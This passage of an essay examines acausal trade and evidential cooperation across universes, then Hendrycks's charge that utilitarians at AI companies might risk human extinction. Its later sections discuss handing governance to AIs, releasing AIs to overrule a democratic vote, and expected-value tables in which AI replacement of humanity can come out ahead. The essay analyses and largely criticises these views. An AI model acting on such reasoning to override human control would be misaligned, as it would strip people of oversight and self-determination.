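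Looking for an exemption doesn't help either. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is for everyone to cooperate unless their name is Dennis. Another player, Dana, has the same reason to make an exception for Dana, so Dennis's decision is evidence that the others will exempt themselves too. Pretending to cooperate is equally pointless. A government on Earth can benefit from looking generous, but distant agents can't see the ruler, and if the ruler makes a half-hearted effort, that is evidence that they are doing the same.

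The same reasoning rules out altering one's own mind to stop caring about consensium. If the ruler did this, it would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere were doing the same, and there would be less consensium for the ruler's present self to value.

Forethought adds that ECL makes it much less important to share power widely on Earth, since even a dictator has enough partners elsewhere. But the outcome then depends on the dictator's view of decision theory. If one person in five accepts evidential reasoning, a randomly chosen dictator has an 80% chance of ignoring the argument. Among a million galaxy owners, about 200,000 would accept the argument and could use their galaxies accordingly.

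This helps explain why Moorhouse and MacAskill count failure at acausal trade as a possible moral catastrophe. In the first row of the table, a ruler who ignores ECL gets 1 unit of value for each dollar instead of 10, losing nine-tenths of the available value even though nothing on Earth seems wrong. A ruler can lose even more by trading badly. If there are no correlations after all, a ruler who funds consensium gets 0.001 units instead of 1, a loss of 99.9%.

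A ruler who is unsure could compare the two risks. Let *p* be the probability that the correlations in the first row exist and are a reason to act. Consensium is then worth about 10*p* + 0.001 per dollar, so it is the better choice if *p* is above roughly 10%. This assumes that we can compare value across decision theories, which may be no easier than comparing it across moral theories. If we can, then by the same calculation with a multiplier of 10³⁰, the ruler should cooperate even if *p* is only about 10⁻²⁷. Oesterheld cites an argument that, in a large enough universe, theories like the evidential one dominate the decisions of anyone who gives them some credence. That argument gives causal theorists a reason to take ECL seriously, but acting on it resembles the gambles that made linear views look fanatical.

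### Whether similar agents have similar values

The first row's correlation of 1% was an assumption, and it is unclear how anyone would measure the true figure. Oesterheld argues that the correlation needn't be large. Even if 99.99% of all agents have no correlation with us, our cooperation would add an expected 10 million cooperators if a billion others had a correlation of 1%. He denies that this is a gamble on a tiny chance. If each of a million balls in a box independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being blue, the box will almost certainly contain roughly 1,000 blue balls.

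This is right if the correlations are independent. But a correlation of 1% might instead mean a 1% chance that the ruler's reasoning is linked to everyone's and a 99% chance that it is linked to nobody's. The expected number of extra cooperators is the same in both cases. In the second case, though, the ruler will almost certainly give up the simulations for nothing, and someone who dislikes risk could reasonably refuse.

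Correlations might also be negative, so that the ruler's generosity is evidence of selfishness elsewhere. Oesterheld finds this implausible, since learning that one agent cooperated would normally make us expect slightly more of the others to cooperate. There is also a limit to how negative the correlations can be overall. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always act the same way. Treating cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, Oesterheld shows that an average agent's covariances with the *n* − 1 others can add up to as much as (*n* − 1)/4 but no less than −1/4. For a million agents, the upper limit is about 250,000.

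A more worrying possibility is that the agents most like us also want the same things, and so have nothing to trade with us. Oesterheld thinks a decision theory is compatible with almost any values. For example, twenty sadists rewarded in hours of torture would have the same reason to cooperate in the donation game as anyone else. He also observes that Yudkowsky and Tomasik both reject the purely causal view but have very different values.

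Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, replies that for two agents' choices to be correlated, they must process evidence in similar ways and have come across similar evidence, as well as accept similar decision theories. In his example, Alice plays a prisoner's dilemma after lunch, either against herself before lunch or against a randomly chosen alien who accepts the same kind of decision theory. Her choice is surely better evidence of what her earlier self chose than of what the alien chose. Buhler therefore expects most correlations to come from a shared origin, which also gives agents similar values. Any remaining partners would have values that are very hard to predict, and trying to serve those values would probably be wasted effort.

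Buhler wrote this in 2023 and doesn't necessarily stand by all of it now, but DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, also finds it plausible that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values. The Center on Long-Term Risk published Oesterheld's paper, but states in its *Overview* of work on ECL that the subject isn't currently one of its research priorities.

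The objection is strong against an altruist who hopes to trade with aliens with different moral views, but weaker against Forethought's argument, because the ruler wants partners who share the ruler's moral values and differ only in what they want for themselves. Selfish people with a common origin fit this description quite well. If the ruler has 10,000 near-twins who are perfectly correlated with the ruler, agree about consensium and each want simulations of only themselves, the multiplier is again 10,001.

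But a near-twin may be too similar. If the ruler regards simulations of someone who merely ate a different lunch as simulations of themselves, then all 10,000 twins share the ruler's private values as well, and the multiplier falls to 1. Private goods that aren't about oneself raise the same problem. Suppose that the ruler's passion is for a certain style of music, and that 1,000 other agents share both this taste and the ruler's consensus values, with a correlation of 50%. Adding them to the first row's million makes the multiplier

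(1 + 500 + 10,000) / (1 + 500) ≈ 21,

so the ruler should fill the galaxies with music. A few close relatives can outweigh a million strangers.

### Partners who may not exist

Nobody has observed any of these agents, so the ruler also has to believe that they exist. Oesterheld thinks they probably do, because several theories in physics imply that they do. Perhaps the simplest is that space is infinite, which the cosmologist Max Tegmark described in 2003 as part of the most popular model of the universe. Even if space were finite, a universe that repeatedly expands and collapses could contain endlessly many civilisations, one after another.

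Even if the ruler thinks there is only a 50% chance that the million partners exist, the expected multiplier falls from about 10,000 to about 5,000, which is still more than enough. Oesterheld argues more generally that our choices matter more if the universe is large, so we should give that possibility extra weight when we act. He notes that people who care about average welfare are an exception. They might do better to act as though the universe were small, because one civilisation has far more influence on the average in a small universe.

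If an infinite universe contains infinitely many agents who share the ruler's consensus values, and infinitely many exact copies who share the ruler's private ones, the multiplier is infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined. Adding up value directly doesn't help either. If the universe already contains an infinite amount of consensium, another dollar from each of infinitely many agents doesn't increase the total.

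One natural response is to count agents within a large sphere around the Earth and let the sphere grow. If it tends to contain a million slightly correlated strangers for every exact copy, the multiplier approaches about 10,000. This gives a sensible answer as long as the proportions even out with distance, but it is hard to explain why the order of counting should matter morally. Oesterheld expects a good theory of infinite value to preserve most conclusions about finite cases. Ethics in general has to rely on a similar hope, since even ordinary charity seems to make no difference to an infinite total. But ECL may depend on it more than most ideas do, because its appeal comes from adding up value across the whole universe.

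Some theories, such as modal realism, would make the argument useless. Under modal realism, every possible world is as real as ours, so everything that can happen happens somewhere, whatever the ruler does. Oesterheld accepts that no act would then seem better than any other.

### What the distant agents would want

Forethought suggests two forms of consensium: hedonium and civilisations of happy people. Hedonium might be the better fit for a group that includes aliens. But the ruler's partners would have to value hedonium for its own sake, and few people on Earth do.

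Reducing suffering is another candidate for the good that everyone shares, though Oesterheld doesn't propose it as one. In his example, it is only one side's goal, and the art lover relieves suffering in return for something else because she knows that agents elsewhere dislike it. If the goal did turn out to be widely shared, a ruler who acted on ECL would first use resources to end the suffering within reach. Once none was left, the ruler would have no reason to convert lifeless galaxies into anything.

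Oesterheld hopes we can learn something about alien values from human psychology and from how evolution and culture shape values. He cites experiments in which psychologists asked people how changes such as legalising marijuana would affect society in 2050. People tended to support a change now if they thought it would make future people more caring and moral. Their expectations about technological and economic development had much less influence. If distant agents feel the same way about us, they might want the ruler to create kind people, whether or not those people were especially happy. Oesterheld treats this only as an illustration, since such findings often fail to replicate and may not apply to aliens.

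Forethought also raises the possibility that civilisations capable of ECL share a preference for things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as survival, growth and knowledge, even if these have no value in themselves. A ruler might go along with this despite caring very little about growth. Suppose that the ruler values a dollar of hedonium at 0.001 and a dollar of growth at only 0.00001. A million agents share the taste for hedonium and a billion share the taste for growth, all with a correlation of 1%. A dollar for hedonium is then worth

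10,000 × 0.001 = 10,

and a dollar for growth is worth

10,000,000 × 0.00001 = 100.

The ruler should therefore spend resources on growth. A hedonist would gain little from this kind of cooperation, because a civilisation can survive, expand and learn without anyone in it feeling much pleasure.

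## Producing what other universes value

Forethought's distant agents all trade for the same good, but a good that is easy to make in one universe may be almost impossible to make in another. In the April 2026 LessWrong post *Universes can specialize*, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that each universe should therefore make whatever it is comparatively good at making. Stein-Perlman uses "diamonds" to mean the good that our universe can most usefully supply to traders everywhere. If people get acausal trade right, our universe will mostly contain diamonds, which may be something nobody here wants.

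"Widgets" are the good that best serves your own values in this universe, which is what you would make if you ignored everyone else. Suppose your preferences are linear and you own some distant galaxies. You could fill them with widgets, but there may be universes with other laws of physics, many of them not made of atoms, where the same effort would yield vastly more widgets or something you value far more. If the people who control such a universe love diamonds, you would both gain by making what the other wants.

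### Two universes and two goods

Suppose we want only widgets, and the people of a second universe want only diamonds. With all its resources, our universe can make 20 widgets, 40 diamonds, or a proportional mix of the two. The second universe is richer and can make 200 widgets or 100 diamonds. Our universe still has a comparative advantage in diamonds, because making one means giving up only half a widget here, compared with two widgets there.

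| | Our universe makes | Second universe makes | Total widgets | Total diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No specialisation | 20 widgets | 100 diamonds | 20 | 100 |
| Partial specialisation | 40 diamonds | 50 widgets, 75 diamonds | 50 | 115 |
| Complete specialisation | 40 diamonds | 200 widgets | 200 | 40 |

In the second row, the other universe spends a quarter of its resources on widgets, and both sides get more of what they want. Complete specialisation would be very good for us, but the diamond-lovers would refuse it because it would leave them with fewer than the 100 diamonds they had without our help. Both sides gain only if the other universe spends between 10% and 40% of its resources on widgets.

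In acausal trade between universes, goods stay in the universe where they are made. One reader of the post objected that trade in this world depends on carrying goods to the people who want them, and couldn't see the benefit of a good that stays in another universe. Stein-Perlman accepts that the basic argument, like ECL, needs people who care about goods they will never see, and expects that many people will. A hedonistic utilitarian easily meets this condition, because they value pleasure equally wherever it occurs. Someone who wanted widgets for their own use would not benefit, because their own universe would be filled with diamonds while the widgets stayed in the other one.

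### One goal instead of a market

Stein-Perlman doubts that the traders would behave like buyers and sellers. They might instead all maximise one combined utility function, much like Oesterheld's compromise goal. In that case, comparative advantage may not matter, especially if the function is roughly linear.

In the example, if the combined function counts a widget and a diamond equally, our universe should make 40 diamonds and the second should make 200 widgets, which is the outcome the diamond-lovers would refuse. If a diamond counts for more than two widgets, both universes should make only diamonds, and if it counts for less than half a widget, both should make only widgets. The partial specialisation that benefits everyone is optimal only if a diamond counts for exactly two widgets, and even then other divisions score equally well. Each universe makes whichever good scores highest given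 its own abilities, regardless of what the other universe is good at.

People might still accept a combined goal that leaves them worse off, if they would have agreed to it before learning which universe they were in. *Acausal Trade*, a LessWrong reference entry, describes two agents, one that needs time and one that needs space. Suppose each controls one universe, which is equally likely to be rich in time or in space, and can get 10 units of value from a universe rich in what it needs and 1 from the other kind. Each can expect 5.5 units if both pursue only their own goals, but 10 if both use their universes for whichever agent's goal is the better fit. A quarter of the time, both universes are rich in space and the agent that needs time gets nothing, but it would have chosen this policy in advance.

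It is unclear how far an agent should go in producing what other universes value. In *Acausal trade: Introduction* (2017), Armstrong assumes that agents owe nothing to those who give them nothing in return, and warns that without this assumption acausal trade might reduce to maximising one universal utility function. An EA Forum commenter similarly argues from ECL that if there is one best compromise for everyone, the commenter's own values should have very little influence on their actions, because those values are only one sample from the values in the universe.

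Some preferences also can't be scaled up. A trader might want the whole of one small universe arranged in a particular way, or one small structure placed in each of many universes. Stein-Perlman suggests that if a tenth of universes are dramatically better at mass production, the other nine-tenths might mostly serve odd wishes like these. Our universe could be one of the nine-tenths. But satisfying an odd wish may not be very profitable. If a distant trader would give a great deal for one particular pattern somewhere in our universe, everyone here who trades acausally could offer to make it, and competition would reduce what they receive to the value of the resources needed to make the pattern.

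### Trading by simulation

To carry out the plan, a technologically mature civilisation would simulate other universes to learn what their civilisations value. It would then fill its galaxies with whichever of those goods it could supply most efficiently. It would also learn from the simulations how others behave, so it could help only those who would help in return. ECL relies on correlation alone, so it doesn't require this reciprocity. Stein-Perlman thinks the difference matters little here, because anyone practising ECL would also want to run simulations to learn what others value.

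A reader of the post objected that what other universes produce is fixed, so however many widgets the second universe makes, we would have 20 more if we also made our own. Stein-Perlman replies that, as in Newcomb's problem, the output of our decision procedure determines both what we do and what a good predictor expects us to do. Similarly, the LessWrong entry argues that a partner clever enough to trade would have predicted a trader's plan to back out at the last moment.

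This won't move a causal decision theorist, but simulation may give one a different reason to trade. Tom Davidson points out in the discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* (2026) that even causal decision theory can recommend trade based on simulations. Suppose we can't tell whether we are real or inside a simulation that the second universe runs to decide whether to make 50 widgets for us. If we are simulated, making diamonds causes those widgets to exist. If we are real, it costs us the 20 we could have made. Let *q* be the probability that we are simulated, and assume that simulated widgets are worthless. Making diamonds is then better if

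50*q* > 20(1 − *q*),

which is true when *q* is above about 29%.

Davidson also thinks that if we are in a simulation, somebody is using it for trade. Our period comes just before civilisation can lock in deals, so traders would want to know who ends up with power, what they value and whether they would trade. Even someone who simulated us for entertainment could sell this information to traders. Someone replying in the thread calls this argument weak, because people produce useful information by accident far more often than they sell it.

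Another critic in the thread worries about free-riding. There are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so traders would have to study a sample and rely on statistics. A civilisation could then give nothing and still benefit from others that had never simulated it. Davidson replies that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each one is simulated about a million times. There might then be a stable arrangement in which each civilisation helps only those it sees helping the civilisations they simulate in turn. Davidson leaves open whether anyone could reach this arrangement, and it seems to require a lot of computation. To see how a civilisation treats the million it simulates, we would have to include those simulations in ours, so our million simulations would contain a trillion more.

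Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, goes further and argues that acausal trade is impossible whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. Heinen criticises a story by Scott Alexander in which civilisations in separate universes simulate each other until they merge into one godlike entity. Perfect simulation does look impossible when two partners simulate each other, because our simulation would have to contain theirs, which would contain ours, and so on without end. But an imperfect simulation may be enough for trade. Suppose the second universe predicts our choice correctly with probability *a*, and makes 50 widgets only if it predicts that we will make diamonds. Making diamonds then gives us 50*a* widgets on average, and making widgets gives us 20 + 50(1 − *a*). Making diamonds is better whenever *a* is above 70%.

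### Acausal normalcy

Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about when this kind of cooperation is feasible, thinks the stories about nested simulations are misleading. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he argues that civilisations could reach agreement far more efficiently by writing out arguments or proofs about each other. He recommends Payor's lemma, a short result in logic, as one tool for this.

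Let *x* be the statement that two civilisations both cooperate, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. Suppose both follow the rule "cooperate if you can prove that, if our cooperation is provable, we will cooperate". The proof then takes six lines:

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*). This is true by logic alone.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*). Anyone who can prove *x* can also prove what follows from it.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. This is the rule.
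4. □*x* → *x*. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*). Lines 1 to 4 are a proof of line 4, so line 4 is provable.
6. *x*. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

Both therefore cooperate without simulating each other. But line 3 is a premise, so each civilisation must already know that the other follows the rule. That may be much easier to learn than the history of a whole universe, but it is still a fact about a civilisation it has never met.

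Critch also thinks that looking for a single partner is inefficient. A civilisation that makes beautiful paperclips for one distant paperclip-lover earns one reward, whereas one that makes something the whole acausal economy values can earn many. This agrees with Stein-Perlman, but Critch adds that civilisations can also agree on norms and refuse trades they object to. He expects the norms to look familiar. People already think you should ask before entering someone's home, and civilisations might also think that aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth or filling our surroundings with copies of themselves.

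These examples all concern boundaries, such as skin, fences and national borders. Critch expects norms about boundaries because a boundary is easy to notice. Anyone who thinks about whether to respect one can imagine many others thinking about the same question, which isn't true of a rule about this season's fashions. He suggests that moral philosophers have long done a rough version of this reasoning.

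A reader asked why civilisations would settle on norms when they could merge their utility functions. Critch replied that merging needs norms of its own, because the parties have to choose a method and guard against anyone who exaggerates their preferences to get a larger share. The choice of method matters a great deal in the two-universe example. Adding widgets and diamonds with equal weights leads to complete specialisation. Nash bargaining, which Critch mentions as an alternative, multiplies each side's gain over having no deal. If the second universe spends a fraction *f* of its resources on widgets, the product is

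(200*f* − 20) × (40 − 100*f*),

which is greatest when *f* is a quarter. This is the partial specialisation in the table, with a gain of 30 widgets for us and 15 diamonds for them. Two civilisations that had never communicated could both work this out, if each knew what the other wanted and could make.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) examines Bostrom's idea that the preferences of advanced civilisations might amount to norms for everyone. It describes coordination without contact as the most speculative way for such norms to form. Very different civilisations might use different decision theories, so their models of one another could be unreliable. Some might also have no interest in what happens elsewhere, or might lie dormant for billions of years until the universe is cool enough for them to compute more efficiently.

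### Partners nobody has observed

When readers asked Stein-Perlman how anyone could know that these universes exist, he declined to argue the point and said the post could be read as starting with "if acausal cooperation works out". He added that people who have thought about it tend to believe in it. One reader agreed that this is some evidence but thought it a poor substitute for an argument.

*Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026) argues that trade with other universes may differ from ordinary trade only in how weak our information is, since we often trade without meeting the other party first or checking afterwards that they kept their side. In one example, a historian learns of an ancient civilisation that wanted apples left in certain places and would pay for them by giving to charity. If its descendants probably still exist, it might be worth leaving an apple. A commenter points out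 that the descendants would presumably check for the apple, in which case the apple causes the donation, whereas nobody in another universe can check what we do.

Weak information might be enough if the reward is large. With a reward of 50 widgets for giving up 20, we should make diamonds only if we are at least 40% confident that a suitable partner exists and would respond. If the partner could make 20 million widgets, a one-in-a-million chance would be enough, which raises the worry about fanaticism again.

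The calculation also ignores partners who want the opposite. Aram Ebtekar objects in *Help me understand: how do multiverse acausal trades work?* (2025) that for every universe that would reward us for doing something, another would reward us for not doing it. If the first has probability *p* and the second has probability *r*, and both offer 50 widgets, diamonds are worth making only if

50(*p* − *r*) > 20.

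Ebtekar doesn't show that *p* and *r* are equal, and they might well differ, since wanting diamonds to exist seems more natural than wanting them not to. But he sees no objective way to assign either probability. Solomonoff induction, a formal method that favours simpler hypotheses, depends on a choice of reference computer. Ebtekar thinks this choice depends on the laws of physics, so a civilisation under different physical laws could reasonably choose differently. He agrees that the objection is much weaker for branches of our own quantum universe, where physics supplies the probabilities. But those branches have the same laws as ours, so they offer less scope for the specialisation that Stein-Perlman has in mind.

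Even if traders agreed on the probabilities, learning what their partners want could be too much work. One of Ebtekar's commenters argues that there are so many possible agents that spending even a femtosecond of one atom's computing time on any one of them would be far too much. Another replies that traders needn't consider agents one at a time. Many agents with very precise ideals might accept the same rough substitute, so a civilisation could aim at what a broad class of them finds good enough. This seems right if values cluster, but our only evidence about that comes from Earth.

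### Whether generous societies would survive

Ebtekar's other objection is that evolution doesn't favour acausal traders. A society that spends even a little of its wealth on strangers in other universes has less to spend on competing with its neighbours, who will eventually replace it. Even if the strangers repay the society by making copies of it, it still dies out at home. The discussion mentions Samuel Alexander's thought experiment about a one-way portal from Earth to Paradise. Everyone who goes through is happy, but they leave no descendants on Earth, so after enough generations the people who remain would fear the portal as they fear death.

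A reader of Stein-Perlman's post tries to make the point mathematically. If we know only the average reward that societies achieve, and otherwise assume the most random distribution, the probability of a society is proportional to e^(β*R*), where *R* is its total reward. If β is positive, societies that give up reward are rarer, to a degree that depends on β. A society that gives up 20 units is two-billionths as likely as one that doesn't if β is 1, but 82% as likely if β is 0.01. The reader gives no reason to prefer either value of β. The formula also describes what to guess when we know very little, not a process that eliminates societies.

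Several of Ebtekar's commenters reply that selection may stop. A civilisation that can rearrange stars might control its own development and face no rivals over vast distances. A trader can also compete as hard as anyone until all the galaxies have owners, and only then make diamonds. It loses nothing by waiting, since nothing in one universe happens before or after anything in another. Selection would still matter if it had removed the desire to trade by then. Selection is therefore a reason to expect fewer partners, but it doesn't show that trading would be a mistake for those who still want to.

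### Whether diamonds would be hedonium

If widgets are hedonium, partial specialisation gives hedonists two and a half times as much of it as they could make alone, but all of it is in the other universe, and our galaxies are full of something a hedonist may consider worthless. If diamonds are hedonium, people here who dislike it should still fill our universe with it, in return for the other universe making what they want. So acausal trade supports making hedonium here only if distant traders want it and our universe can make it with relatively few resources.

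In acausal trade, our universe should make what it is comparatively good at making, which may not be hedonium. Suppose a galaxy here can produce 1,000 units of hedonium or 10 of art, and a galaxy elsewhere can produce a million units of hedonium or 100 of art. Making a unit of art means giving up 100 units of hedonium here and 10,000 there, so we should make the art. Nobody knows the real figures. One reader of Stein-Perlman's post guesses that our universe is most likely to differ from others in how densely intelligent species evolve. If they evolve unusually densely here, traders elsewhere might offer us something in return for leaving promising planets alone.

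Demand is just as uncertain. Hedonists may be unusually common among acausal traders, because they don't mind where pleasure occurs. But other traders might outbid them by pooling their offers for something they all value. Emery Cooper, one of the experts Stein-Perlman consulted, expects goods that serve several values at once to be important, because many values concern groups of complex minds and are partly compatible. Suppose a galaxy of hedonium is worth 100 to hedonists and nothing to anyone else, while a galaxy of complex societies is worth 30 to each of five groups of traders. Together those groups would offer up to 150 for the societies, and the hedonists would have to look for a universe with less competition for its resources.

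## The charge that this goal puts living people at risk

Most of the proposals so far leave living people alone. The hedonium shockwave would pass around inhabited systems, and the division of the galaxies would keep the whole Milky Way for people with ordinary values. But Hendrycks (2026), an AI safety researcher, argues in *Suicidal Compassion* that people who want such a future endanger everyone alive. Hendrycks believes that utilitarians at AI companies picture a cosmos full of blissful AIs, and that some of them might risk human extinction to get it.

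### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Utilitarians care how much wellbeing there is, not who has it.
2. AIs could have far more wellbeing in total than humans, so by utilitarian standards the best future consists mostly of AIs.
3. People may one day have to choose between making sure that humans survive and keeping that future possible.
4. Some utilitarians would then accept a risk of human extinction.
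5. People with utilitarian-inspired views have a lot of influence at AI companies, whose systems may soon be capable of causing extinction.

Hendrycks concludes that the American public should regard utilitarianism in the AI industry as a severe insider threat. He illustrates the third step with the example of a democratic vote to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians who thought AIs would govern better might see the result as a terrible loss of future wellbeing, and might release AIs capable of overruling the voters. They couldn't guarantee that humans would survive.

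In the fifth step, Hendrycks offers facts about named people. Dario Amodei, the CEO of the AI company Anthropic, shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two central organisations of effective altruism and now works at Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on the personality of its AI, was once married to MacAskill. We can learn from these facts who knows whom, but not what any of them would do after such a vote. Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction and that they may want something closer to Bostrom's plan of reserving part of the universe for humans, but he worries that nobody can control the outcome that precisely.

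Hendrycks cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior to us, and about 5% because AIs would be fitter to survive. Hendrycks calls the second group accelerationists and considers utilitarians the greater danger, partly because their concern for wellbeing sounds kind. But this is one person's estimate, and it covers the whole profession rather than its leaders. Someone who isn't a utilitarian can also think AIs would be morally better than us, for example because they expect AIs to be more honest.

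Hendrycks also quotes two researchers on giving AIs control, both with ties to Forethought rather than to an AI company. Tom Davidson wrote that a takeover by humans might be worse than a takeover by AIs, though Hendrycks notes that he was comparing AIs with a single human dictator, not with a democracy. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein argues in an essay for Forethought that we should hand control to AIs that reflect carefully on philosophy, because they would probably be wiser and more virtuous than people and so more likely to bring about a near-best future.

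Adelstein's proposal is evidence that some utilitarians want AIs in charge, but a handover need not lead to extinction. In an interview with Forethought, Adelstein discusses versions of it with elected AI representatives, and whether humans should be able to take back control. The fourth step is therefore mostly Hendrycks's inference from what utilitarianism seems to recommend, so it matters a great deal whether the theory does recommend it.

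### What the critics and the accused have said

None of the people Hendrycks names appears to have answered him directly, but Amodei rejected a related charge in November. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity should, in many cases, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei has often called for human control and that Anthropic trains its AI not to undermine human oversight.

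Amodei's own answer was that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". The blogger thezvi quotes the answer at length in *Being Against Handoverism*. Amodei compares this to autocracy, which he would reject even if it produced better decisions, because a society shouldn't give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He is more open to AIs carrying out whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. According to thezvi, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also disavows the idea of a handover.

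Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and points to more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Someone who secretly planned to overrule the voters would also deny it. But the reason Amodei gives isn't utilitarian. If he means it, he would refuse to take Hendrycks's fourth step even if he expected AIs to produce far more happiness.

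Williams also cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Supporting a handover can easily be confused with expecting one. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a large AI company who said that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. His greatest fear was that everyone might die, which is not the attitude Hendrycks warns about.

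In the EA Forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, the original poster disagreed with Hendrycks's conclusions but thought the essay was well informed and needed an answer. One commenter said that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about human extinction, and that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs might feel nothing, suffer or fail to create a flourishing future. Another pointed out that even someone who wants a maximally flourishing AI has to solve the alignment problem first, since an AI with arbitrary goals wouldn't pursue anyone's wellbeing. Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped to start the effective altruism movement, similarly says in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026) that many effective altruists have devoted their lives to making AI go well for humanity.

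The argument has also reached a wider public. In *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) responds to a wave of press coverage of effective altruism and to the scorn that met an essay by Adelstein on why insects matter more than people. Smith has some sympathy for utilitarianism. For example, taking a billion dollars from Elon Musk and dividing it among 10,000 ordinary people would give each $100,000, and Musk would hardly notice. But Smith thinks we get along with the theory by ignoring it in awkward cases, such as the "utility monster", an insatiable person who gets more and more while everyone else nearly starves. He expects AI to make such cases harder to ignore.

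Smith asks, as one example, what risk of extinction we should accept for a chance at utopia. He says that utilitarianism has trouble with death, because it isn't clear whether being dead counts as zero or as an unlimited loss. The total view answers this by counting a death as the loss of whatever wellbeing the person would have had, along with any effects on other people, and extinction as the loss of all the wellbeing there would ever have been. Bostrom tried to estimate how much that is.

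### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimates what humanity loses by settling space later than it could. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

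simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second by Bostrom's rounding. If we count only biological humans and assume that each star can support ten billion of them, he still puts the loss at about 10¹⁴ lives a second.

Bostrom concludes from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the supercluster is usable for one billion, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of its value. Raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point wastes the same amount in expectation, because it adds a 1% chance of losing everything. Bostrom therefore considers a one-point reduction in the risk worth a delay of over ten million years.

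On this reasoning, people who want a universe full of bliss should be extremely patient, while someone who cares only about people alive today has much more reason to hurry. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If advanced AI could save all of them, someone who cares only about the living should accept a year's delay only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A total utilitarian should accept the same delay for a reduction of one ten-millionth of a percentage point.

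So even if a future of blissful minds would be best, it doesn't follow that we should risk extinction to reach it. If extinction would prevent that future, the future's enormous value is a reason to avoid the risk. Hendrycks's conclusion follows only if we also assume that waiting would lose the best future for good, or that the future would go just as well without us.

### Now or never

The vote in Hendrycks's example might be a case of the first kind. Suppose the vote permanently rules out a cosmos of blissful AIs, and the future under human control is worth 7% of the best feasible one. (MacAskill's estimate for futures in which humanity survives is 5% to 10%, though it doesn't assume permanent human control.) Suppose also that if the utilitarians release their AIs, the result is either the best feasible future or the end of everything. Releasing the AIs then maximises expected value whenever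 the chance of success is above 7%, even if the chance of killing everyone is 90%. If human control is worth far less than 7%, as linear views suggest it would be if people stayed near one star, a tiny chance of success is enough.

Hendrycks is right about what the theory recommends here. But voters can change their minds, and the utilitarians would have billions of years in which to persuade them. If there is a 20% chance that a later generation reaches the best future safely, respecting the vote is worth

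0.2 + (0.8 × 0.07) = 0.256,

and releasing the AIs makes sense only if the chance of success is above about 26%. The more likely it is that people will eventually come round, the less reason utilitarians have to gamble.

### If AI successors count as our heirs

The second possibility doesn't depend on anyone thinking that time is running out. Most extinction scenarios, such as an asteroid impact, leave nobody to settle the galaxies, but AIs that killed or outlived us could build their own civilisation. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an EA Forum post, argues that total utilitarians have no clear reason to expect this to be worse than the alternatives, because on their view it doesn't matter whether AIs share human preferences. The crucial question, according to the post, is whether such AIs would be less likely than the alternatives to be conscious or to create conscious beings.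 A commenter replied that it makes sense even for total utilitarians to keep unaligned AIs from controlling resources.

The answer depends on how good the future would be if AIs replaced us. Suppose that if we build a powerful AI now, there is an 80% chance that humans keep control of a future worth 1, and a 20% chance that AIs replace us. If we wait a century, humans are certain to keep control, but we lose a ten-millionth of that value.

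| Value of the successors' future | Building now | Waiting a century | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.9999999 | Waiting |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9999999 | Waiting |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.9999999 | Waiting |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9999999 | Building now |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.9999999 | Building now |

Building now is better only if the successors' future is worth at least 99.99995% as much as ours. A utilitarian who thinks AIs would do almost as well as humans should still wait. But in the last row the successors would do better than we would, so the chance of replacement becomes a reason to build the AI, and a utilitarian who could raise that chance from 20% to 100% should do so.

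The table leaves out the deaths of everyone alive, but on the total view they make almost no difference. At 10²⁹ lives a second, losing eight billion lives equals a delay of less than a billionth of a billionth of a second. A total utilitarian can sincerely call human extinction terrible and still find that it hardly affects the calculation.

Valuing the successors' future at 2 would take a lot of confidence. If there is a 50% chance that they would feel nothing, their future has to be worth 4 in the other case for the average to be 2. We also can't tell what they feel by watching how they behave. Smith recalls that for years after a major depression he reacted normally while feeling very little. He would shout as if angry but feel calm. If behaviour can mislead us this badly about a person, it is even weaker evidence about a machine that has learned from human writing.

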